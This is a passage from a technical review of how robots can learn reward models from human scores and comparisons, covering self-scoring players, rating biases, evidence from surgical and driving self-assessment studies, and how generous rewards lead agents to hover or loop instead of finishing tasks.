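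Sketching is a poor fit for tasks in which speed matters or movements repeat, such as walking, as its developers acknowledge. The cup task is also hard to sketch, because tipping over the jar doesn't undo any progress with the cup, and the player has to decide whether to lower the curve and for how long. If the curve dips when the jar tips over and climbs back to 1 when the cup reaches the shelf, the final frames count as successes even though the jar is lying in view. A hard landing creates the same problem, since a dropped cup and a gently placed one both end up on the shelf.

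### Choosing between clips

Asking which of two clips is better removes the need for a scale. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, made this practical for neural networks. People watched pairs of clips lasting one to two seconds and picked the better one, called them equal or said that they couldn't compare them. The reward model adds up its predicted rewards over each clip to get totals R₁ and R₂. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the probability that a person prefers clip 1 is

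exp(R₁) / (exp(R₁) + exp(R₂))

If the total predicted rewards of two clips differ by 1, the person should pick the clip with the higher total 73% of the time, and if they differ by 3, 95% of the time. Chess ratings use the same idea, since the difference between two players' ratings predicts who will win. The loss is −log of the predicted probability of the person's choice. Christiano and colleagues also assumed that people answer at random 10% of the time, because someone can press the wrong button even when one clip is obviously better.

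With 700 human comparisons per task, simulated robots did nearly as well as robots trained on the true reward, though each task had only one run with human feedback. The researchers chose comparisons because people seemed to give them more consistently than absolute scores, but they reported no measurements of this. To test the loss functions separately from human error, they had a program supply either comparisons or the exact total reward of each clip. On the robot tasks, the reward model learned much better from comparisons, probably because the total rewards varied so much in size. On Atari games, neither had a consistent advantage.

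*Interactive Robot Task Learning* (Hindemith, Bruns and colleagues, 2022) provides the best direct evidence that people are better at comparing movements than scoring them. Thirty people taught a humanoid robot to swing a ball on a string into a cup. Some rated each movement from one to five stars, while others picked the better of two movements. The robot learned faster from the choices, although both groups described the experience in much the same way. The two formats used different learning algorithms, and neither used a reward model. In a follow-up, the team replaced the people with a camera that measured the distance from ball to cup, and concluded that the quality of the human feedback explained the difference.

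This seems to conflict with White and colleagues' finding that ratings worked as well as choices or better. One likely reason is that their participants used only two classes and had seen examples of good and bad behaviour. The people giving stars had to apply five grades consistently without ever having seen the movement done properly, so they had to invent a scale as they went. Players who have attempted the cup task 20 times would have more experience on which to base their scores.

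Choosing between two attempts also loses information. If a player tips over the jar in both, choosing the better one doesn't record that both were bad. From a thousand such choices, the reward model could learn to rank failures precisely, with nothing in the data to show that they are failures.

Scores can also be turned into comparisons after the fact. Liu, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Boosting Feedback Efficiency of Interactive Reinforcement Learning by Adaptive Learning from Scores*, collected a number from 0 to 10 for each whole episode, paired the episodes up and trained on the pairs with the Bradley–Terry loss. Three hundred scores give 44,850 possible pairs, although these contain no more information than the 300 scores did. To allow for careless scoring, the method softens each label according to the gap between the scores:

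label for the better episode = 1 − 1 / [2(gap + 2)²]

A gap of half a point gives a label of 0.92, and a gap of five points gives 0.99. The softening is therefore mild, and a 6 is still labeled as almost certainly better than a 5.5.

When a program did the scoring, the method matched or beat a comparison-based method that received more than three times as many answers. But each score covered an episode of 250 to 300 steps, while each comparison covered two 50-step clips, so the total footage was similar. In the human test, people used about 300 scores to teach a simulated arm to press a button. Liu and colleagues report two users in one sentence and four in another, so the result shows little more than that the method can work with people.

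Their interface would suit a game, though. It showed each new episode next to four that the user had already scored, two with similar predicted rewards and two with similar movements. Users could revise the old scores or skip the new episode. In a game, this would let a player compare today's placement with a similar one they gave a 6 yesterday.

A slider between two clips records how much better one is. In Wilde, Bıyık and colleagues' *Learning Reward Functions from Scale Feedback* (2021), the slider runs from −1 to 1, and the position for clips P and Q is

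ψ = (R_P − R_Q) / β

with anything beyond the ends counting as −1 or 1. The value of β differs between people. If P is better by 2, a person with β = 4 moves the slider halfway, and a person with β = 2 moves it all the way. The method estimates β along with the reward function and assumes that people place the slider with a normally distributed error.

In two experiments, 18 and 14 people taught a robot how they wanted it to serve a drink. The reward function learned from ten slider answers predicted their further answers better than the one learned from ten ordinary choices with an "about equal" option. But people did not rate the robot's resulting behaviour significantly higher, and they found the ordinary choices slightly easier. The team estimated from pilot trials that the error in placing the slider was 0.35, or three and a half steps, so much of the 4.4 bits in the table would be noise.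 The reward function was a weighted sum of a few hand-picked features, such as the height and speed of the movement. Fitting a neural network to camera images would take far more than ten answers.

### From an episode's score to a reward for each action

The robot needs a reward for every action, but a player may score only the whole episode. Usually, the reward model outputs a reward at each step, and the loss compares only the total with the player's score. At ten steps a second, the 18-second cup episode has 180 steps, whose rewards must add up to 3. Many combinations of rewards have that total, so you can't tell from one episode which actions were bad.

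A second episode helps if it differs in only one respect. Suppose the player repeats the attempt without swinging into the jar and scores it 8:

approach + lift + swing + place = 3

approach + lift + place = 8

The swing must then be worth −5. Training works similarly across many episodes, because the same kinds of movement recur in different combinations. This method fails when two things always occur together. If players who swing wide always tip over the jar, the scores aren't enough to determine whether the swing or the fall lowered the score by 5 points, and the robot may learn to avoid harmless wide swings.

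Tests in simulation suggest that this can work well. Liu and colleagues used 250 and 500 scores from a program on two tasks and found that the learned reward, after rescaling, closely followed the true reward at each step. Christiano and colleagues found that 1,400 simulated comparisons produced slightly better policies than the true reward. They suggest that the reward model gave some of the reward to earlier actions that usually led to success, which made the task easier to learn.

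Scoring smaller pieces gives the model more information, but the scores may not add up to the player's judgment of the whole episode. In the original cup episode, the player gave the five stretches 8, 5, 9, 1 and 8. Weighted by time, these average 7, yet the player gave the whole episode a 3 because the jar mattered more than everything else. If engineers use the stretch scores as rewards, avoiding the jar raises the total by only about 11%, from 126 to 140 (each stretch's score multiplied by its length in seconds). A robot that didn't avoid the jar could make up the difference by spending two more seconds on something that scores well. If engineers also ask for an overall score, they can check the total against it and give the jar its proper weight.

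Differences in episode length can also distort what the robot learns. If the loss compares the player's score with the average reward per step rather than the total, two placements that each score 8 both get about 8 per step. Reinforcement learning adds up those rewards, so at 10 steps per second, before discounting, a 12-second placement earns 960 and an 18-second one earns 1,440, and the robot learns to work slowly. Fitting the reward to comparisons can have a similar effect. Adding the same amount to the reward at every step doesn't change the predicted choice between clips of equal length, but it can change whether the robot does better to finish early or keep going. Christiano and colleagues avoided this problem by shifting the predicted rewards to average zero and removing early endings from their tasks. A real cup task ends when the cup is on the shelf, so engineers need to fix the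 episode length or deliberately choose how much each extra step is worth.

Longer clips make sharing out the reward harder, but they are easier to judge. Christiano and colleagues found that the model learned more per clip but less per frame from longer clips, and that people shown very short clips spent much of their time working out what was happening. Players scoring their own attempts already know this, so they might manage with shorter clips.

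### Generous players and fast players

When many people score the same clips, engineers can see who scores generously. All the workers in Yu and colleagues' study watched the same movements, so the large differences in their scoring had to come from the workers. On average, a worker's pattern of scores differed significantly from those of 84% of the others in the group that scored from 0 to 10, and from 58% in the group that chose between good and bad.

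Self-scoring removes that shared reference because each player scores only their own clips, and the clips differ in ways that depend on the player. In a small example, two players each place the cup twice, once cleanly and once bumping the jar.

| | Speed | Clean placement | Bumping placement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Player A | 10 cm/s | 4 | 2 |
| Player B | 20 cm/s | 9 | 7 |

Both players think a clean placement is worth 2 points more than one that bumps the jar. If engineers pool the scores and fit a reward function based on cleanness and speed, the function adds 2 points for a clean placement and 5 for the extra 10 cm/s. It fits the scores with zero loss. But it gives a fast placement that hits the jar 7 points and a slow, clean one 4, so a robot that couldn't be both fast and clean would move fast and hit the jar.

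Player B may simply be a generous scorer. An obvious remedy is to give each player an offset, a number that the model adds to all of that player's scores:

score = 2 + 2 × (clean) + c × (fast) + g × (player B)

Here "clean", "fast" and "player B" are each 1 if true and 0 if not, c is the reward for speed, and g is how much more generous B is than A. Any c and g that add up to 5 fit the four scores equally well, so the scores can't determine either value.

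| Reward for speed (c) | B's extra generosity (g) | What the robot prefers |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | Fast and bumping |
| 2.5 | 2.5 | Fast and bumping |
| 0 | 5 | Slow and clean |
| −2 | 7 | Slow and clean |

Collecting a thousand more episodes from each player wouldn't help if A still always moved at 10 cm/s and B at 20. In practice, some detail of the training determines the values of c and g. For example, a common technique penalises large numbers in the model, and if it applied equally to c and g, it would make them both 2.5. The robot would then hit the jar because of a setting unrelated to anyone's opinion of speed.

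Switching to another loss doesn't solve this either. A ranking loss on the pooled scores keeps the order 9, 7, 4, 2, which places a fast attempt with bumping above a slow, careful one. Comparing only each player's own attempts removes the effect of generosity, and the model correctly learns that clean attempts are better. But A's two attempts are equally slow and B's are equally fast, so the model can't learn about speed from these comparisons. Training a separate reward model for each person, as Kharyal and colleagues did, avoids mixing different scales, but neither player's model would have any examples of the other's speed.

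Having both players score the same clip separates B's generosity from the value of speed. For example, both could watch A's slow, clean placement, which A scored 4. If B gives it a 9, B is 5 points more generous and speed is worth nothing. If B gives it a 4, the players are equally strict and speed is worth 5 points. If B gives it a 6, B is 2 points more generous and speed is worth 3. Asking each player to make some attempts at both speeds would also work, but they would have to play unnaturally and might play worse.

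Players also differ in how much of the scale they use, so engineers need several shared clips of different quality to estimate both the offset and the spread. People in the 0-to-10 group repeated their exact score only a quarter of the time, so a handful of clips at each quality level would give a much more reliable estimate than one.

The correction also assumes that B scores A's clip by the same standard as B's own attempts. If B is strict with other people and lenient only with themselves, B might give A's placement a 4, and the model would still assign speed a value of 5.

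## How accurately players judge their own actions

Few people who teleoperate robots have scored their own attempts in a way that others could check. The closest case is RoboCrowd, the café experiment by Mirchandani and colleagues. For two weeks, people with a university ID card could control two robot arms by moving a matching pair of smaller arms. 231 people recorded 817 episodes. They spent 54% of the time on the set tasks, 10% on a tutorial and 36% playing around, for instance trying to unwrap a sweet with the grippers.

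### Sweets, challenges and points in a café

Each day, players could choose between two tasks, and the team compared how long players spent on each. On the first day, one task was to pick Hi-Chews out of a bin and the other was to pick Tootsie Rolls, and players could keep what they picked. They spent twice as long on Hi-Chews as on Tootsie Rolls. In a separate survey of 16 people, 81% preferred Hi-Chews.

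To test whether difficulty appeals to players, the team offered the same sweet in an open bin and in a closed zip-up bag, which players had to open and close. Players spent 4.2 times as long on the bag as on the bin. The team takes this as a sign that harder tasks interest people more. But opening a bag takes longer than reaching into a bin, and a success with the bag earned twice as many leaderboard points, so the figure probably overstates the appeal of the difficulty itself.

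Players who opened the leaderboard page recorded significantly more demonstrations than other players, and their demonstrations were of higher average quality. Unlike Cornman and Wolff, the team did not assign the leaderboard at random. Keen players were probably more likely both to look at it and to keep practising, and anyone who stayed longer had more chances to open the page.

After every attempt, the player marked it as a success or a failure on a tablet. Successfully picking from a bin earned 10 points, and succeeding at a harder task earned 20. Players also rated, from 1 to 5, whether the robot had done the task "in the way that I wanted". The researchers later graded each stretch of the recordings. Smooth work with no more than two retries earned a 3, and work with slight errors or up to four retries earned a 2. Clumsy work, or a method very different from the experts', earned a 1,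 and free play earned a 0.

Players who rated themselves low tended to get low grades from the researchers, but those who rated themselves high got grades across the whole range. If the same holds for self-scores in general, engineers can learn more from a low score than from a high one.

Some mismatches were not misjudgements. A player who set out to unwrap a sweet and managed it could honestly give a 5, while the researchers graded the same movements as free play. The researchers also counted taking two sweets at once as a slight error, but few players would have regretted doing so. Players were grouped by the lowest rating they gave in any episode, so the comparison is of little use for judging whether they could tell their better attempts from their worse ones.

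The accuracy of the success marks is unknown, because the team compared only the survey ratings with its grades. The robot learned by copying, so the marks did not serve as a reward either. For each task, the team trained one policy on expert demonstrations alone, and another first on café and expert recordings together and then on the expert recordings alone. Across 40 trials per policy, the café data raised the success rate on three of the four bin tasks by 5 to 20 percentage points and lowered it slightly on the fourth. No policy completed either of the longer tasks, but the café data increased the number of steps completed with the zip-up bag and reduced it with a jelly-bean dispenser. Some policies picked up several sweets at a time, as players had. The team used café recordings of every grade, so the experiment did not test whether players' own marks could identify the better ones.

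### Drivers who did not recognise their own driving

People may also be wrong about how they usually move. In *Do You Want Your Autonomous Car To Drive Like You?*, Basu, Yang and colleagues (2018) had 15 students drive a 9.6-mile route in a simulator with a steering wheel and pedals. In a later session, the students rode as passengers through parts of the route, driven in four styles: aggressive, defensive, another participant's and their own. The researchers did not tell them that their own driving was included. They also changed the scenery, reordered the tasks and smoothed out some of the wobbles to keep the students from recognising a recording by its quirks.

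The students rated how much they would like each style for everyday use and how similar it was to their own driving. The researchers calculated how defensive each drive was by averaging standardised measures, such as the distance to the car in front and the speed through a turn.

On each task, 80 to 93% of the students preferred the style they thought was closest to their own. In defensiveness, the style they thought was their own had a correlation of 0.86 with the style they preferred, but only 0.40 with how they had actually driven. Between 46 and 67% failed to pick out their own driving, whereas about 75% would have failed by guessing. On average, the students had driven more aggressively than the style they preferred, though the difference was clear on only two of the four tasks.

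On those two tasks, several students thought they drove more cautiously than they did, but on a third, which involved changing lanes behind a slowing car, several thought they drove slightly more boldly than they did. One student, watching a replay of their own lane change, said the car had left more room than they would have.

This supports learning from people's judgements instead of copying their actions, since people wanted a style they had not demonstrated. It also gives a reason to doubt scores that rest on a player's self-image. A player who thinks of themselves as gentle may remember a rough placement as gentle and score it accordingly. However, the students were judging style, not how well they had driven. Part of the difference between how they drove and what they preferred may also come from sitting in the passenger seat, where people tend to like lower speeds.

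### Surgeons at a robot's controls

Robotic surgery, which is also a form of teleoperation, offers far more data. A surgeon at a console moves a pair of handles, and instruments inside the patient follow. Trainees often grade their own operations, and a supervisor grades the same ones. One common grading form, GEARS (Global Evaluative Assessment of Robotic Skill), covers depth perception, use of both hands, efficiency, sensitivity to force, autonomy and control of the robot.

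In a conference abstract published by SAGES, a surgeons' society, Berges, Vedula and colleagues (2017) compared trainees' and supervisors' scores for 56 robot-assisted hysterectomies. Their scores correlated at 0.53 for force, 0.50 for control, 0.47 for efficiency and 0.44 for autonomy, but only 0.29 for use of both hands and 0.21 for depth perception. Trainees and supervisors sometimes disagreed even about who had performed a given step. Vanity is unlikely to explain all of these disagreements, so memory or attention probably played a part.

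The experts' own scores are imperfect measures of performance. In *Intraoperative robotic-assisted low anterior rectal resection performance assessment using procedure-specific binary metrics*, assessors used GEARS to score videos of robotic bowel operations, and the average reliability between assessors was 0.49. If two experts' scores have a correlation of 0.49, the scores of a trainee who knew the true quality of every operation would have a correlation of only √0.49, or 0.7, with a single expert's scores. Dividing the 0.47 for efficiency by this maximum gives about 0.67. The adjustment is rough because the reliability comes from a different operation, but it suggests that trainees judge themselves somewhat better than the unadjusted figures indicate.

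A correlation doesn't show whether people score themselves too high or too low. Beginners often overrate themselves. In *The value of a 1-day multidisciplinary robot surgery training* (Beulens, Brinkman and colleagues, 2019), 20 novices assessed themselves after a one-day course. They reported mastering nearly all the requirements, but most could not reach a proficient score on the simulator's basic exercises.

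Showing people a measured score seems to reduce this optimism. In *Effects of Automated Skill Assessment on Robotic Surgery Training* (Brown and Kuchenbecker, 2023), 29 trainees with no robotic experience moved pegs with a surgical robot five times. About half of them saw automatically calculated GEARS scores after each attempt. These trainees rated their own improvement significantly lower than the others did, although the two groups did not differ significantly in how much they improved.

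Doctors further into their surgical training, by contrast, tend to rate themselves lower than their supervisors do. Kendrick, Clark and colleagues (2021) collected 7,382 evaluations from 14 institutions for *The reliability of resident self-evaluation of operative performance*. Residents (doctors in specialist training) and their supervisors gave different ratings in 46% of cases, and the resident's rating was lower in 80% of those, or about 37% of all cases. The gap grew as residents gained experience.

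Other studies also found that surgical residents underrate themselves. In *SIMPL data, complex procedures* (2026), supervisors judged residents competent in 35.8% of evaluations of stomach and oesophagus operations, while residents judged themselves competent in 20.6%. Residents also underrated themselves in *Entrustable professional activities in general surgery*, which matched 1,155 pairs of ratings. In *Residents underestimate their robotic performance* (Yoder, Elson and colleagues, 2024), residents underestimated how much of a robotic operation they had performed, compared with the time logged by the console.

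The setting may explain why the direction of the bias changes. Residents have much more reason to be modest than players who score themselves alone and compete on a leaderboard, because a supervisor has watched the same operation and a false claim of competence could embarrass the resident or harm a patient.

Kendrick and colleagues report that residents who overrated themselves also had the lowest average scores from their supervisors. Arithmetic produces part of this pattern, which would appear even if residents picked their self-ratings at random. A resident who gets the bottom grade from a supervisor can only agree or overrate, and the reverse is true at the top grade. The pattern therefore does not by itself show that the worst performers have the least insight.

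*Quantifying Soft‐Surgery in Cochlear Implantation* (2026) reports how gently 30 specialists inserted a hearing implant into the inner ear without a robot. The surgeons' self-ratings had no relation to the measured quality, and the insertions they rated highest were often below average. They also couldn't tell which of their two insertions had gone better, even when they had rated them three or more points apart out of 10. These results are more worrying for anyone fitting a reward model.

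One remedy for generous scorers is to compare each player's attempts only with one another, but this works only if players can rank their own attempts correctly. They can probably do so when a jar falls over in one attempt, but they may not be able to when the difference is how hard a cup touched the shelf, particularly if the controls transmit no force to their hands.

Some self-scores are much more accurate. In *The feasibility and benefit of unsupervised at-home training*, trainees practising keyhole surgery scored their own stitching on a form with separate entries for instrument handling, tissue handling and errors. Their total scores correlated at 0.77 with an expert's. The trainees reported more errors than the expert did, with a median of 11 against the expert's 3.

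### How much a typical self-score reveals

The figure is similarly moderate outside surgery. *A meta-analysis of self-assessment and language performance in language testing and assessment* combined 67 studies with more than 68,500 participants and found an overall correlation of 0.466 between people's ratings of their own language skills and their performance.

One way to interpret a correlation r is to pick two people or two attempts at random and ask how often the one with the higher self-score is really better. If both sets of scores follow a bell curve, the probability is

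1/2 + arcsin(r)/π

With r = 0.466, the answer is 65%. Tossing a coin would give 50%.

| What people judged | Correlation with the outside measure | Pairs in the right order |
|---|---|---|
| Gentleness of an ear-implant insertion | −0.08 | 47% |
| Depth perception in robotic surgery | 0.21 | 57% |
| Defensiveness of their own driving | 0.40 | 63% |
| Language skills | 0.47 | 65% |
| Sensitivity to force in robotic surgery | 0.53 | 68% |
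| Stitching, on a detailed form | 0.77 | 78% |

The percentages are approximate because real scores bunch at a few values and the studies did not all use the same kind of correlation. Most of this research measures whether better performers rate themselves higher than worse ones, whereas training a reward model requires knowing which actions are better, including among actions by the same person. A player may know they are clumsy without knowing which of their 20 placements was best.

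In the language studies, accuracy also varied significantly with the form and type of the criteria, training in self-assessment and the number of questions. In an older meta-analysis, Falchikov and Boud (1989) found that students' and teachers' marks agreed more closely in advanced courses than in introductory ones. A game that asks only "How did you do?" after a player's first attempt is therefore likely to get inaccurate scores. Asking separately about the jar, the landing and the path would probably give better ones.

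### Why a self-score goes wrong

Players may score an action higher because it is their own. This self-flattery is the most obvious possible bias and one of the hardest to demonstrate, because a fair test needs the same person to score the same clip with and without knowing whose it is. Basu and colleagues had people rate their own driving without knowing it was theirs, but never had them rate it knowingly. People may also score a robot generously because it is still learning.

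Players may also judge an action by how it turned out. Suppose a player drops a cup onto the shelf the same way five times. The cup stays upright four times, and the player scores each of those drops an 8. The fifth time, the cup rolls off and the player scores the drop a 1. The average is 6.6, and over enough episodes the effect of luck averages out, so the reward model learns roughly how good it is to drop a cup. But averaging doesn't correct for damage that nobody notices, such as a handle weakened a little by every drop, so all five scores are too high.

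In one café episode, a player got a sweet out of the zip-up bag after several retries at every step, but had not closed the bag when the episode ended. The researchers gave it a 1, the lowest grade for work on a task. A player might well have called it a success because the sweet was out of the bag.

Some players don't know what a fault looks like. In *Laypersons versus experienced surgeons in assessing simulated robot-assisted radical prostatectomy*, 149 crowdworkers scored videos of simulated robotic operations using a version of GEARS, a rating scale for robotic surgical skill. Their scores did not distinguish skilled surgeons from less skilled ones, but the scores of two experienced surgeons did. The crowdworkers were scoring strangers, so they had no reason to inflate the scores.

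Beginners also seem to judge their own work less accurately than experienced people do. *Structured assessment of a cadaveric orthopedic surgical training program* (2025), a small study of veterinary surgeons, found that residents' self-ratings agreed with experts' ratings more closely than those of less experienced interns. Zaharoff, Spalazzi and colleagues (2026), in *The Value of Self-Assessment in Robotic Surgical System Training*, gave an online course to experienced robotic surgeons and to people with no medical background. The beginners rated themselves higher on average (4.29 against 3.57) but did slightly worse on the test. This is weak evidence, because each group had only about six people and the test measured knowledge more than handling.

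Examples may help players judge their own actions. *Video-based interventions to improve self-assessment accuracy among physicians*, a systematic review, concluded that watching a benchmark performance may help less experienced doctors judge themselves, while more experienced doctors may benefit from watching their own performance. A game could show players a placement worth a 3 and another worth a 9 before asking for their first score. Players probably need less help than doctors to see what went wrong, because moving a cup is far more familiar than operating on a prostate.

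Players with a poor view of the robot make errors of judgment that skill cannot fix. When Mirchandani and colleagues tested their system with ten people, the participants sat right in front of the robot but paid little attention to its arms hitting each other or its wrist cameras hitting things on the table. The team added an alarm that went off when the arms came close to colliding. Someone controlling the robot remotely through a camera has fewer chances to notice a bump and may score the episode as clean.

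Finally, the scoring may encourage players to overrate their attempts. In the café, marking a failed attempt with the bag as a success would have earned 20 points, as much as two successes with the bin. The temptation was probably weak, because players kept their sweets whichever button they pressed and the points only moved them up a leaderboard. There is no evidence that anyone cheated. A prize could make the temptation stronger, since a player who succeeded in six out of ten difficult attempts could score 200 points instead of 120 by marking all ten as successes.

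Suppose players make 100 attempts and 60 succeed. If they mark half of the 40 failures as successes, 75% of the 80 success marks are correct, and all 20 failure marks are correct. A reward model trained on these marks will give a typical failure a 50% chance of having succeeded. If players mark every attempt as a success, the marks contain no information about which attempts succeeded.

The damage is greater if players inflate their marks selectively. Few would claim success after throwing the cup on the floor, but many might if it ended up leaning against the edge of the shelf. The reward model would then learn that leaning is nearly as good as standing. Awarding the same points whether players mark a success or a failure would remove this incentive, though players could then climb the leaderboard by failing quickly. Another option is to audit the marks.

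Because these causes call for different remedies, it is worth finding out which one is at work. Each predicts a different result when designers change one thing about the game:

| Cause | What to change | What should happen if this is the cause |
|---|---|---|
| Self-flattery | Mix players' own clips with other people's, unlabelled | Scores for their own clips fall |
| Judging by the outcome | Stop the replay just before the cup settles | Lucky and unlucky drops get the same score |
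| Not seeing faults | Have players score other people's clips | They miss the same faults |
| Poor view | Add a second camera to the replay | Scores fall for episodes with hidden bumps |
| Points for success marks | Pay the same for either mark | The share of success marks falls |

### What only the player knows

An outside scorer avoids some of these problems but may overlook a near miss. Suppose a player intends to move the robot past the jar with five centimetres to spare, but slips and clears it by a few millimetres. An onlooker sees a clean pass and gives an 8, while the player knows how close it was and gives a 4. The lower score is more useful because a robot that repeats the movement with slight variations will sometimes hit the jar.

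The trainees who practised stitching may have reported so many more errors than the expert counted partly because they included near misses, slips they could feel but that didn't show on the video. They may equally have judged themselves too harshly, and the figures fit both explanations.

The reward model can't learn from a near miss that the robot's cameras don't pick up, just as it can't learn from a jar falling out of their view. If the cameras can't resolve a gap of a few millimetres, scores that reflect the player's better knowledge of that gap act like random error.

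Players can also let how hard an action felt affect their score, regardless of how well it worked. If a player finally grasps the cup on the fourth attempt, they may give the episode a 9 because they are proud of it, while another player may give the same episode a 4 because it was exhausting. If engineers want to know which tasks are hard to control, they can ask about effort in a separate question and keep the answer out of the reward.

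An attempt can also succeed at the task without doing what the player intended, as when lag makes the gripper set the cup down on the left of the shelf instead of the right. With a single score, the player has to choose whether to report the success or the mismatch. Mirchandani and colleagues asked about both, with a success button for the task and a rating for whether the robot did it as the player wanted. The button is closer to the reward that engineers need. They could use a low rating alongside a success to spot recorded actions that the player didn't intend, which matters if a robot is going to copy them.

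## How generous and shifting scores change what the robot learns

A player can rank every attempt correctly and still teach the robot the wrong behavior. If the scores are all a little too high, or the player's standards change over the weeks, the robot may learn to hover over the shelf or go round in circles. Most of the evidence comes from people scoring a robot or a simulated agent as it learns, so it shows how these scoring habits affect a learner, but not how common they are when players score their own attempts.

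### Praise for a failing learner

Much of this research uses TAMER (Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement), in which a person watches an agent and presses one key to approve and another to disapprove. To allow for reaction time, TAMER spreads the credit for each key press over the actions just before it, then fits a reward model to the results. The agent takes the action the model predicts the person will like most, without planning ahead.

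Knox and Stone (2014), in *Framing Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*, examined the records of 46 people who had trained TAMER agents, 27 of them to play Tetris and 19 to drive a simulated car out of a valley. Forty-five gave more positive reward than negative, and the other gave equal amounts. Good performance doesn't fully explain this, because the trainers of eight Tetris agents gave more positive reward than negative even though those agents couldn't clear ten lines a game and many of them averaged less than one.

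People are also generous before the learner has improved. Thomaz, Hoffman and Breazeal (2006), in *Reinforcement Learning with Human Teachers*, had 18 people teach a simulated robot called Sophie to bake a cake by sending it positive and negative messages. On average, 69.8% of the messages were positive, and most people sent mostly positive messages even in the first quarter of training, well before Sophie was behaving correctly. Several said they believed Sophie would learn better from positive feedback. The researchers also suspected that people stopped sending negative messages because Sophie didn't visibly react to them.

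The robot's appearance may also affect how generously people score it. In *Use of Winsome Robots for Understanding Human Feedback (UWU)* (Eggers, Dai and Gombolay, 2025), 14 people watched recordings of a robot arm moving a soft toy, pressing one key for good and another for bad as they watched. A tablet on the robot displayed either a cute face with large, low-set eyes or a plainer one. The ratio of positive to negative marks averaged 2.65 for the cute face and 1.71 for the plain one, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.061), and a faulty gripper affected part of the study. It is more striking that both averages were above 1, because half of the recordings each person saw were failures, although a failed attempt can contain movements that deserve a positive mark.

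Players who score their own recordings have no learner to encourage, so this kind of generosity should be weaker, though they could still inflate their scores to flatter themselves or climb the leaderboard. The scale may matter more than these motives. On a scale from 0 to 10, even a strict player can't give a negative score, so a 2 for holding the cup over the shelf rewards the robot for holding it there unless engineers shift the scores down.

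### Why the robot may never put the cup down

Suppose the reward model gives +0.1 for each step in which the robot holds the cup safely above the shelf, and +1 for setting it down, which ends the attempt. With a discount factor of 0.99, hovering forever is worth

0.1 + 0.99 × 0.1 + 0.99² × 0.1 + … = 0.1 / (1 − 0.99) = 10

If the robot instead earns 0.1 for each of 20 steps and then sets the cup down, it gets about 1.8 for the steps and 0.8 for finishing, or 2.6 in total. It would earn more by never finishing, even though finishing earns ten times as much as any single step. For finishing to be the better choice, its reward would have to exceed 10, which is 100 times the reward for a step. A player using a 0-to-10 scale can't score finishing that much higher than hovering if hovering scores more than 0.1.

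Subtracting 0.2 from every score reverses the order. Hovering now costs 0.1 a step, and finishing earns 0.8.

| Behaviour | Value with the original scores | Value after subtracting 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Hover forever | 10 | −10 |
| 20 steps, then finish | 2.6 | −1.2 |
| 20 steps, finish, start again at once, and so on forever | 13.9 | −6.1 |

The shift matters in the first two rows because one behaviour ends and the other doesn't. Adding a constant c to every score adds

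c(1 − γᴺ) / (1 − γ)

to an attempt that lasts N steps, and c / (1 − γ) to a behaviour that goes on forever. If c is positive, longer attempts gain more, so generous scores reward the robot for dragging things out. If the task never ends, every behaviour gains or loses the same amount. Subtracting 0.2 takes 20 off both hovering and repeated finishing, and repeated finishing stays 3.9 ahead.

Knox and Stone, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward* (2012), named this the positive circuits problem. A positive circuit is any sequence of actions that brings the agent back to where it started with more reward than punishment. They trained new agents, with different discount factors, on the reward models that the 19 trainers of the simulated car had produced. With a factor of 1, all 19 agents used up the 400 steps allowed without getting out of the valley, as did 18 of the 19 with a factor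 of 0.99. But all 19 collected more predicted approval per attempt with a factor of 1 than with 0. Each of the five failing agents that the researchers watched was repeating roughly the same circuit.

Those trainers had been teaching short-sighted agents and might have scored far-sighted ones differently. Knox and Stone therefore had 42 people train a simulated robot in real time to cross a small maze, with discount factors from 0 to 1. Success fell steadily as the factor rose, and 35 of the 42 reward models contained at least one positive circuit. With factors of 0.99 and 1, most people gave more punishment than reward. Some were probably adapting to the robot, but the robots also behaved worse at those factors and so deserved more punishment.

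The arithmetic doesn't depend on who gives the scores, so it also applies when players score themselves. However, players want to finish, so their recordings are unlikely to contain long hovers. A reward model that scores one image at a time cannot distinguish the first second of hovering from the hundredth, so it would reward both.

### Ways to stop the hovering

Subtracting a constant works if every attempt ends in success. If a failure can also end an attempt, negative scores may make it worthwhile to fail quickly. Suppose dropping the cup ends the attempt and the player scores it −0.3. After the subtraction, dropping the cup immediately gives a total of −0.5, while carrying it for 20 steps and finishing gives −1.2, so the robot does better by dropping it immediately. Knox and Stone rejected all-negative rewards because designers would have to know beforehand that every ending was a good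 one.

Amin and colleagues' rewards, derived from success labels, avoid both traps because they penalise waiting and failure. The software could use players' success marks to determine when to apply the failure penalty. Luo and colleagues use a simpler reward of 1 for finishing, which also gives the robot no reward for hovering. But neither design uses the player's detailed scores, including the low score for a hard landing.

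Another remedy is to discount future reward heavily. If each step earns +0.1 and finishing earns +1, the robot prefers to finish when the discount factor is below 0.9, because hovering is then worth less than 1. TAMER uses a factor of 0, so the robot doesn't plan loops to collect future reward. In the maze experiment, people trained robots most successfully with that setting.

However, a short-sighted robot gives little weight to later consequences. At ten steps a second and a discount factor of 0.9, the score for a jar that falls two seconds from now counts for only 12% of its full value. With a factor of 0.5, a reward 20 steps away counts for about a millionth, so the player's scores have to guide the robot at every step. The robot also learns less about the purpose of the task. In a later version of the maze experiment, Knox and Stone blocked the usual route after training. Nine of the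 19 successfully trained robots with a factor of 0.99 found another way to the goal, but none of those with a factor below 0.9 did.

That version used a third remedy, making the task continuous. As soon as the robot reached the goal, the program moved it back to the start, so finishing led to more reward. People then trained robots about equally well with every discount factor below 1. In a physical cup task, if the robot waits through a 12-second reset without reward, repeated finishing is worth only about 3.5, and hovering is again worth more. To avoid this, the training software would have to cut out the reset and join the end of one attempt to the start of the next.

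This may not work on a real robot. The maze had 30 cells, and the program recalculated the value of every cell about 40 times per step. Knox and Stone also tried a program that concentrated on cells near the robot, which is closer to what software must do when there are too many situations to evaluate. The median number of steps to first reach the goal rose from 70 to 250. They suspect that generous scores made familiar cells look better than unexplored ones, whose values started at zero, so the robot stayed where it had already been praised.

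Eggers and colleagues tried correcting the feedback directly, with a version of TAMER that checks whether a person is praising bad actions and, if so, randomly turns some of the praise into criticism. In a small grid world, it earned more reward than ordinary TAMER when half or two-thirds of the feedback was positive. But it uses the task's true reward to judge whether praise is deserved, and a team that had such a reward for the cup task would have little need for players' scores.

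### Scores meant as advice

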